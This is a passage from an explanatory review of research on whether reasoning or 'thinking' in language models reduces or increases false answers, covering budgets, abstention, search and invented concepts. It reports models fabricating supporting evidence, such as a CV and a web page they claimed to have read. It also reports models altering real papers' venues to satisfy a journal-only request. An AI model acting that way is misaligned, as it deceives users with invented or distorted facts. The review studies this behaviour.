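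The researchers therefore compared texts about the same question, some containing a false fact and others only true facts. They used only questions with at least ten texts of each kind, and left out those that the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy with only true facts. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

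When the researchers pooled all the questions in SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 36% lower when one of the model's facts was false. If the fitted lines pass through zero, accuracy would be about 16% lower among answers to the same question. A model that is right 50% of the time when its facts are all true would then be right about 42% of the time when one is false. On EntityQuestions, the difference would shrink from 55% to 14%. By this rough calculation, less than half of the gap remains on SimpleQA Verified and about a quarter on EntityQuestions.

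The false facts may still not be the cause of what remains. In a survey of 312 papers and reports, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Gekhman and colleagues observed the false facts and did not insert them. On a run where the model happens to be less certain of the answer, it may be more likely both to produce a false fact while thinking and to answer wrongly. Some of the accuracies also come from as few as ten texts, and random error in the horizontal-axis values flattens the fitted line, which can push its slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm. A direct test would insert a true or a false fact into the same thinking text and compare the answers.

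Gekhman and colleagues also estimated that keeping only the thinking with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of that improvement came from choosing thinking that mentioned any facts, true or false. False facts in the thinking are therefore a warning sign, but the evidence that they cause wrong answers is modest.

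Many of these false facts may be recall failures. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that in nearly 70% of cases where a model made a factual error in its reasoning, it knew the fact but got it wrong in that context.

### Whether complex questions benefit more

Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped models no more on complex questions than on simple ones. They tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, and counted a question as complex if the benchmark labeled it as needing reasoning or several steps. If thinking helped mainly by breaking a question into parts, complex questions should have benefited most.

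They concluded that better recall explains most of the benefit on these questions. That is plausible, since 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one fact, but the findings are much weaker evidence about complex questions in general. The complex group was small, so its results were uncertain, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they were compatible with no benefit or a substantial one. Complex and simple questions also asked about different facts. If the facts in the simple questions were harder to recall, that difference could have hidden an effect of complexity.

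The choice of measure matters as well. The researchers calculated the relative improvement in pass@*k* for every *k* from 1 to 100 and averaged the results, giving each a weight of *k*:

benefit = Σ *k* · (pass@*k* on − pass@*k* off) ÷ (pass@*k* off), divided by Σ *k*

With these weights, more than half of the result comes from values of *k* above 70, and the first answer counts for one part in 5,050. The weights suit a study of what a model can reach in principle, but they are almost no help in judging whether a single answer to a complex question is more likely to be right with thinking on, which is what the folk claim is about.

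*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It uses chains of three or six facts and asks about each chain in two ways. One question asks when a Russian scientist died, identifying him only as a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Vladimir Putin first became president. In the easier version, the model answers each step separately and is given the correct answer to the previous step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and then on.

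| | Three facts, asked separately | Three facts, one question | Six facts, asked separately | Six facts, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63.3% → 63.9% | 41.4% → 46.9% | 60.5% → 67.7% | 21.9% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.2% → 66.0% | 21.1% → 49.3% | 60.9% → 68.6% | 17.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4% → 65.2% | 43.2% → 49.6% | 63.9% → 68.9% | 27.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 72.5% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 62.9% | 74.6% → 77.2% | 41.3% → 51.7% |

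Thinking added 5 to 28 points when the model had to connect the steps in a combined question, compared with 1 to 9 points when it answered them separately. The test has only 166 six-fact questions, so individual figures could be off by several points, but thinking helped more with the combined question for all four models. The large gains on FRAMES are consistent with this.

These gains could come from better recall alone, rather than from breaking up the question, because improvements in recall compound when a question needs several facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recalls any given fact 80% of the time with thinking off and 88% with thinking on. Thinking then adds 8 percentage points on questions about one fact. On a question that needs three facts, it raises the chance of recalling all of them from 51% to 68%, a gain of 17 points.

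Compounding is probably only part of the explanation. For Qwen3-14B, thinking hardly changed accuracy on the separate steps of the three-fact chains but raised accuracy on the combined questions by more than 5 points. Writing down the scientist's name gives the model a new starting point for finding the year of death, just as written steps help with a long calculation.

Other tests give mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that thinking improved Qwen3-8B by 4.2 points on TriviaQA but only 2.7 points on HotpotQA, although HotpotQA questions more often require combining facts. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026), thinking helped two models most on questions that required linking several pieces of evidence, where they gained 15.4%, compared with 8.0% on counting questions. But the models were given a text containing the evidence, so that test measures how well they combine facts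 more than how well they recall them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gekhman and colleagues had few complex questions and used a measure that depends little on the first answer, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one You and colleagues found. The larger gains also come from questions that link up to six facts, while a question can be labeled "complex" when it requires much less. Thinking is likely to help more when a question links many facts. Gekhman and colleagues' result does show that thinking can also help with questions that aren't complex.

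The folk claim is therefore too narrow in covering only complex tasks. A model may also get a short question about one obscure fact wrong when it answers immediately but correct when it thinks first. Calderon and colleagues use the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The question needs one fact and no reasoning, but it asks for that fact in reverse, from the club to the band (Oasis). How rare a fact is, and which end the question starts from, can matter as much as the number of steps.

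The question about the chemist is difficult in both ways because it links two obscure facts. Thinking could help the model recall the adviser's name and then use that name to recall the university. If the model never stored who the adviser was, thinking will rarely help, and a wrong guess at the name would make it look for the wrong person's university.

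## Whether more thinking tokens reduce false answers

Most of the gains from turning thinking on came from short thinking. GPT-5 doubled its share of correct answers on SimpleQA with fewer than 500 thinking tokens per question. People who trust slow answers more than fast ones would expect longer thinking to help further.

### Fourteen models on closed-book questions

Zhao and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, which ran 14 reasoning models with thinking on and varied its length. Besides SimpleQA and FRAMES, they used 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, which covers things many people look up, such as the highest hockey stadium in India. They ran models with effort levels, such as GPT-5, at each level from low to high. They gave Gemini 2.5 models budgets of 256 to 2,048 thinking tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. For the open Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill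 models, they added "Wait" up to 12 times to extend their thinking.

Accuracy mostly leveled off as models used more thinking tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many at high effort as at low, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its thinking and gained less than two points. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their thinking more than doubled again. The two Gemini models improved on SimpleQA up to a budget of 1,024 tokens, but not from 1,024 to 2,048.

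The share of wrong answers often rose. These are the models with a clear change on SimpleQA:

| Model | Change in wrong share with longer thinking |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

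R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved the most, but it still gave more wrong answers than other open models in the study, such as Qwen3-8B.

GPT-5's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 24.5% with thinking off to 14.9% at low effort, then rose to about 24% at high effort. It still answered about twice as many questions correctly at high effort as with thinking off. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers fell from 82% with thinking off to 41% at low effort, then rose to about 56% at high effort.

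The models' answers also became less reliable on average. If GPT-5's accuracy stayed near 41%, the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 26% at low effort to about 37% at high effort. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation gives a rise from 65% to about 72%. At high effort, the models also attempted questions they had declined at low effort and got most of those wrong, so the rise doesn't show that longer thinking made worse the answers they would have given anyway.

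Extra thinking tokens helped more in mathematics. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, also used "Wait" to make models think longer, including Qwen3-8B. That model solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems with thinking off, 47% with 2,000 thinking tokens and 73% with 20,000. Its score dropped at 8,000, 10,000 and 24,000 tokens, but the set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. The same method did not consistently improve the model's results on Zhao and colleagues' factual questions. A model can use extra tokens to try another approach to a mathematics problem or check a calculation, but it has no comparable way to check a date it has only partly learned.

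Ghosal et al. (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, doubt that gains from longer thinking always reflect better reasoning. They attribute the gains to how a model's uncertainty interacts with the measure of success. By contrast, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* reports that smaller models became more accurate on open-domain factual questions. But its approach combined longer thinking with training on reasoning traces and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. This could have given the models information they lacked.

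### Questions the model had declined

A model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%. If the share of wrong answers rises while accuracy stays the same, the model must be abstaining less. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this also held for individual questions. They took one answer from each model at a lower setting and one at a higher setting, then looked at the questions where only one of the two answers was wrong.

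When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined, and the other 5.0% were to questions it had answered correctly. On the other two tests, more than 85% of the new wrong answers were to previously declined questions. The improvements came mostly from declining questions that had previously been answered wrongly. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong on SimpleQA, it declined 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8%.

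So longer thinking mainly changed how willing these models were to answer. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because a model that gets few questions right has few right answers that could become wrong. Suppose a model declines 60 questions and gets 10 right. If longer thinking turned the same fraction of each group into wrong answers, 86% of the new wrong answers would still come from the declined questions.

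Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. When its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, correct answers replaced 71.5% of the wrong answers it stopped giving. FRAMES questions often need several steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer them even when it had not finished working them out.

The experiment does not explain why some models attempt more questions after longer thinking while others attempt fewer. Most had instructions to answer only when sure, so longer thinking may have changed how sure they seemed. But GPT-5 mini had no such instruction, and its share of wrong answers still rose by more than 15 percentage points.

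More thinking can also have opposite effects within one model. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases, some of which gave too little information for a diagnosis. With thinking off, the model made a diagnosis anyway in 24.2% of those cases. The rate fell to 18.9% with a budget of 128 thinking tokens but rose again to 23.2% with 2,048. In *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low, the opposite of its trend on SimpleQA.

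### How a guess gathers support

GPT-OSS-20B shows its full thinking text, so Zhao and colleagues could read what the model wrote between a question and a false answer. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers. At low effort, the model went through several years, leaned toward 2012, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

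At high effort, the model went through more years and arrived at "maybe in 2005". It supported this guess with a CV that might list the fellowship and a page of 2005 fellows that it described having read, although it had no search tool and could not consult either. After repeating the year many times, it answered 2005. The correct year is 1993, which the model had in effect ruled out by asserting that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001.

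At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B made a similar mistake on a question from FRAMES. The question asked for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years before *Wonderlands*. The answer is Handsome Jack, from *Borderlands 2*. The model dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022, so it chose a different game, from 2014. It then described an alien vessel called the Ark as that game's villain and cited a wiki it could not open. Late in its thinking, it considered the correct years, 2012 and 2022, but dismissed them.

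Once a model has written an invented CV, it can use that CV as evidence when generating later tokens, just as a list of earlier kings helped Gemini name Nepal's tenth.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. They measured where the false answer first appeared in GPT-OSS-20B's thinking on SimpleQA. On average, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They interpret this as false answers appearing earlier, but the thinking at high effort was more than eight times as long. If the texts they measured differed in length by a similar factor, the false answer appeared about three times as many tokens into the thinking at high effort. The percentages therefore show that the model spent a larger share of its thinking on an answer it had already proposed, but they don't show that it proposed the answer sooner.

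As with the false facts in Gemini's thinking, the invented support may not cause the false answer. A model that would answer 2005 anyway may still invent supporting details first.

### What computation cannot add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why accuracy on such questions has a ceiling. Consider a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, where the question itself makes every possible answer equally likely. While the model thinks, each new token depends on the question, the text so far, the model's weights and chance. Only the weights can contain information about the answer, and thinking does not change them. Information about the answer can therefore pass from the weights to the thinking and from the thinking to the reply, but it cannot increase on the way:

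information in the reply ≤ information in the thinking ≤ information in the model

This is an example of the data-processing inequality. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts the limit into a minimum error rate. If there are *m* equally likely answers and the model has stored *I* bits of information about which is right, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*

One bit of information can halve the number of equally likely candidates. With 1,024 candidates, log₂ *m* is 10. A model with no stored information has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%, however many thinking tokens it uses. With 4 bits of stored information, the minimum is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. These rates count abstentions as errors.

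The real error rate can be much higher than the minimum. Without any information, a guess among 1,024 candidates is wrong 99.9% of the time. A model with four bits of information might have narrowed every question down to 64 candidates, in which case a guess is still wrong 98% of the time. Another model with four bits, and therefore the same minimum, might know 40% of the answers outright and nothing about the rest, and be wrong about 60% of the time.

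A second version of the bound separates wrong answers from abstentions:

wrong share ≥ share of questions answered − (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*

If a model with no stored information answers 80% of such questions, it gets at least 70% of all the questions wrong, whereas if it declines them all, it gets none wrong. So when longer thinking makes a model answer more questions without making it more accurate, the model must give more false answers. The evidence that longer thinking makes a model answer more questions comes from the experiments, not the mathematics.

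The argument assumes that the answers to different questions are unrelated and that every candidate is equally likely. Real questions often break both assumptions. A chemist's adviser is more likely to have studied at a large university than a small one, and the adviser's name or nationality may narrow the choice. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for unequal probabilities, and its minimum error rate is lower when one answer is much more likely than the others.

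A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many bits a real model has stored about a given question. The bound proves that a ceiling exists but doesn't show where it is, so it can't show that GPT-5 stopped improving because it reached the ceiling. Even with thinking on, the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall some facts they had stored, and a better way of thinking might have recovered those facts.

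Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has the information but hasn't fully used it, and information-limited if the information is weak or missing. A short stretch of thinking may recover most of what the model can recall, which would explain why turning thinking on helps and lengthening it usually doesn't. If the model never stored the name of a chemist's adviser, longer thinking mainly gives it more opportunity to generate reasons for a guess and then answer with it.

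### Thinking with a search tool

A search tool raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, because the documents it finds can contain information that the weights lack. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which combine obscure clues. One question asks for a 1980s animated film whose allegorical theme is the subject of a 2023 article by someone who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

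With search, more thinking raised the share of correct answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Among the questions that were answered, the error rate fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, GPT-5 mini used nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

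With search, the model replaced many wrong answers with right ones when it did more thinking. A change in how often it answered can't explain the improvement, because it attempted about 58% of the questions with little thinking and 61% with more. But the extra thinking may not account for all of the improvement, since a model that works for longer can also run more searches.

Giving a model more thinking tokens can make it less accurate if it then answers without reading the documents available to it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of multi-hop questions for which it could retrieve documents. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, the model more often answered without opening any. The share of such answers rose by 5.7 points on HotpotQA, 24.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 points on MuSiQue, and the model lost a net 44, 67 and 73 correct answers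 respectively. Thinking seems to have replaced reading in many of these cases. This isn't a general effect of thinking, because in the same study GPT-5 mini was more accurate at medium effort than at minimal.

### When the answer is in the prompt

The information limit also doesn't apply when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions about three kinds of small world whose true state a program can check. The first kind is a grid world, where a model reads descriptions of rooms and answers questions about the objects in them, or predicts what a fire or flood will do next. The second uses chess positions, and the third uses long records of a software agent's work at a computer terminal. Here, a hallucination is any answer that contradicts the world's true state.

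Thinking had very different effects in the grid worlds and the terminal records. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers at each level of thinking. The terminal figures are calculated from the published accuracy.

| | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, grid worlds | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, grid worlds | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
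| GPT-5.5, terminal | 13.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal | 20.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 13.8 |

In the grid worlds, thinking made no difference to GPT-5.5's error rate and slightly increased Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's increase came mainly from questions about cause and effect, where its hallucination rate rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the highest thinking level. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer thinking gives a model more chances to invent steps between the present state and the future one. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 less well, since GPT-5.5 got about a quarter of these questions wrong at every level. Its errors may come from misunderstanding how the grid world works, which more thinking would not correct.

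On the terminal records, a low level of thinking removed more than half of GPT-5.5's errors, and further increases had small, uneven effects. Sonnet 4.6 improved with each increase. Both models did worst on questions where the correct answer was that the record didn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without thinking, 76.9% at medium and 84.3% at high. There were only about 100 such questions, so these differences are a few answers each and don't establish a trend.

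Thinking made the largest difference on chess questions. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 48.3% of them with thinking off and 0.3% with thinking set to medium (one error in about 350 questions). Some questions gave only a list of moves and asked how many pieces one side had lost. GPT-5.5 got 85.4% of those wrong with thinking off and none wrong with thinking on. Following a long game means updating the board after every move, as in the puzzle with the cups. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so a model with thinking off had little room to work through the moves in its visible reply. An ordinary chatbot without that limit might do better with thinking off than these figures suggest.

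### Tasks on which longer thinking does harm

More thinking can also lower accuracy when a question is easy and the prompt contains distractions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so they built new tests.

In the simplest test, the prompt contains two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and finally the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its thinking grew longer. When the distractions were code snippets, accuracy fell to about 80%. In its thinking text, the model tried to use every detail in the prompt, and it sometimes considered the simple answer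 and then returned to the distractions.

Another version imitated famous puzzles. In one example, a room of people had a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead of answering "1". OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

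The third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Without thinking, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With longer thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it some other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking in two ways. In one setup, they requested different thinking budgets. In the other, they had each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second setup showed larger differences. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such decline when the researchers set the budget. A model may think for longer on a particular attempt because it is already confused, in which case the extra thinking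 didn't cause the error. The evidence that longer thinking does harm is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy on the counting task fell in both setups.

Logic puzzles show the same discrepancy. When no reasoning budget was requested, longer attempts by Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate. As the requested budget increased, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, while o3's improved on the largest puzzles.

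Later work supports a modest version of the finding. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that stopping at a moderate thinking budget can save a lot of computation while keeping accuracy comparable, so very long thinking is more often wasteful than harmful. The counting tests matter most to users who ask a simple question about a long pasted document or email thread, because much of the text will be irrelevant.

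### Thinking cut short

A small amount of thinking can be worse than none if the model has to stop in the middle. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example from Skywork-R1V3, an open model that answers questions about images. On 900 exam questions, the model scored 68.9% with thinking off and 61.6% with thinking capped at 1,024 tokens. With a cap of about 2,000 tokens it scored 67.7%, still below its score without thinking. The score rose to 72.3% at 4,000, 75.2% at 8,000 and 76.0% at 16,000.

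With the largest cap, the model used 1,272 tokens on average, so a cap of 1,024 must have interrupted many of its answers. In another test, the developers left the cap high but blocked words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which often begin a new line of thought. The average length fell to 1,040 tokens, close to the smallest cap, yet the model scored 74.1%. Interruption therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy, because the model did nearly as well when it used fewer tokens but could finish. The test measured only accuracy, and the cap covered the whole response, so some of the additional failures may have been missing answers rather than false ones.

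Whether cutting off thinking early leads to a false answer depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, its thinking stopped after working out the new birth year, 1958, and it wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

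Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often when it ran out of thinking tokens. When asked about the bond set for a prisoner in Florida in 2006, it declined to answer with a budget of 256 tokens. With 512, it made up a search in which several news sources agreed on $2 million, and gave that figure. The correct amount was $3,000. The smaller budget prevented a false answer by stopping the model before it could invent evidence for one.

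Experiments that cap thinking can therefore confuse the effect of less thinking with the effect of unfinished thinking. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", addresses this by measuring every effect against how much the model actually thought instead of the cap. It also generates eight uncapped answers to each question and groups them by length, to compare short and long thinking that the model finished.

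## Questions with no true answer, and demands that conflict with the facts

If the little-known chemist never took a doctorate, there was no adviser or university to name, and the model should say so or say "I don't know". Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with a true answer, which a model might reach by recalling or working out more. When no true answer exists, every specific answer is a hallucination, and thinking can help only by leading the model to decline or to correct the question.

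Research on such questions often compares "reasoning models" with ordinary ones, which mixes the effect of training a model to reason with the effect of letting it think about one question. Training changes the model's weights, so it affects all its answers, including those it gives with thinking off. The folk claim concerns only thinking about one question, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Things that do not exist

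To build *PhantomBench*, researchers at the University of British Columbia recombined pieces of real terms and names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of two other names became "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 invented concepts.

Some questions asked whether the concept existed. Others took that for granted and asked what it meant, when it began or where it came from. A grading model counted a reply as a hallucination unless it expressed doubt, pointed out a problem with the question or otherwise abstained. The researchers ran six small open models on the full set and used subsets for the rest of the 23 models. This table shows the percentage of hallucinated replies for a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

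| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |

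The researchers classed DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GPT-OSS-20B as reasoning models. Both hallucinated more than most of the ordinary models, except when asked directly whether an invented term existed. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 4% of the invented terms when asked that question, but it answered 73% of the questions about their origins as though the terms were real.

These models differ in more than reasoning, though. Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, had the highest rates. The study did not include the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model that DeepSeek built its version from, so the figures don't show what the reasoning training changed. Size may also matter, since Qwen3-32B hallucinated more than Qwen3-14B on every type of question.

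GPT-OSS-20B had lower hallucination rates at medium effort than at low effort on all four questions, for both terms and named entities. This improvement is uncertain because the rates cover only finished answers, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before finishing. It finished 25% of its answers about where a term came from, so the true rate could be from 11% to 86%. On questions about meaning, it finished 80%. Even if every missing answer there had been a hallucination, the rate would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. In the other seven comparisons, the improvement would disappear under that assumption.

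If longer thinking caused the high rates, medium effort should have produced higher rates than low effort. The result therefore suggests that the causes are things that stay the same when the effort changes, such as a model's training and size. It is weaker evidence about immediate answers, because GPT-OSS-20B thinks at both levels.

Invented concepts can be used to test how a model handles obscure real ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts closely tracked abstention on rare real concepts (a correlation of 0.78), but not on common ones (0.31). A model that readily explains the invented "entermolecule chemistry" is therefore likely to answer confidently about an obscure real chemist. The researchers also read 64 replies in which a model abstained and found false information about related topics in 17% of them.

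### Unknown or nonexistent

When a question contains a name that a model has not seen in training, the model can reply that it doesn't know the name or that no such thing exists. *PhantomBench* accepts both replies. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) accepts only the first, because its questions concern real things that the models could not have learned about. It tests 13 models, with thinking off and on, on 300 questions about features that the Minecraft wiki documented after March 2025.

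One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the models had only older pages about other kinds of armor, or no pages at all. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages it had did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide zero points.

When the models had no pages to consult, thinking significantly lowered the share of correct abstentions for 8 of the 13 models and raised it for none. The average drop was 14 percentage points. Differences in training can't explain this, since each model used the same weights with and without thinking. In most of the lost abstentions, the model instead denied that the thing existed. The finding about thinking changed when Thakur and colleagues counted these denials as abstentions.

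How serious the drop is therefore depends on how bad one considers a false denial to be. A player who has just found copper horse armor will know the denial is wrong and lose little, but someone asking about a drug approved last month might believe it. The denial is also a hallucination, since the model has nothing to support it. Thinking seems to turn "I have no record of this" into "this does not exist", which would be correct for "entermolecule chemistry" but wrong for a recent invention.

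Retrieving pages helped more reliably than any thinking setting. A single search for relevant pages significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting, even though the pages never contained the answer. With those pages in the prompt, thinking helped some models and hurt others.

Other tests that compared the same model with and without thinking found smaller effects. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that thinking made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions. Some of Liu and colleagues' grid-world questions tested whether a model recognized that it had not seen enough to answer. With or without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 got 3.4% of these wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1.1% wrong. Missing information is easier to spot in these questions because the prompt lists everything the model has seen.

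### Requests that the facts cannot satisfy

Sometimes a true answer exists but breaks a condition the user has set. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The journal-only condition was deliberately hard to meet, because much of the best-known work in this field appears at conferences. The prompt also required every field to be filled in and allowed no explanation, so the models could not say that they had run out of journal articles.

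Niimi tested the same two models at two settings each, and calls these conditions "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models. GPT-5.2 ran with thinking off and at medium effort. Gemini ran at "minimal", its lowest level, and at "high". Students checked each of the 250 records per condition against Google Scholar. In the table, the rates for invented papers come from the published counts, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error.

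| | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

With little or no thinking, the models mostly ignored the condition and listed the conference papers they knew. With thinking, they violated the condition far less often but altered or invented more records. Altered and invented records together rose from about 13% to 22% for GPT-5.2 and to 25% for Gemini.

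The forecasting paper "Autoformer" appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. In one record produced with thinking on, the model gave the correct title, authors and year but listed the paper in a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with a made-up volume, issue and page range. In one example produced without thinking, the model correctly listed a similar paper, "Informer", in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, though this clearly violated the instructions.

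A user who asked for journals can see immediately that conference proceedings don't match the request. An invented paper can be exposed with one search, because nothing comes up. But a search for "Autoformer" finds a real paper by the right authors, and many people would stop checking there. The false detail is also the one that satisfies the request, so the user has the least reason to question it. Niimi gives the example of a chatbot that presents a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision because a lawyer asked for binding precedent.

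With thinking, GPT-5.2's open violations fell by 62 points, while its altered and invented records rose by 9. Most of the difference was real journal articles, which the user had wanted, so Niimi's description of the result as a trade of honest violations for distortions covers only part of the change. Only 56% of GPT-5.2's records were correct in every detail without thinking, compared with 66% with it. Gemini's share fell from 63% to 49% with thinking.

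Thinking made both models better at meeting the condition, but whether that made their records more accurate depended on the model. The prompt contributed a lot to this result, as it would if it asked for the university where the chemist's adviser studied and forbade any reply except a name. Niimi recommends giving a model an explicit way to say that it can't satisfy a request, though the experiment did not test how much that would help.

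### What training to reason does to abstention

Other studies test whether reasoning training makes a model worse at declining to answer. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers also deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

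Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from. They did worse even in mathematics, where they had the most training. When a question lacked information, they often made it up and solved the resulting problem.

This comparison is fairer than one between unrelated models, but the reasoning models had new weights and thought before answering, and either difference could have caused the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The early stages generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made abstention worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports a larger effect from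 similar training, which reduced the share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined from 30% to 8%.

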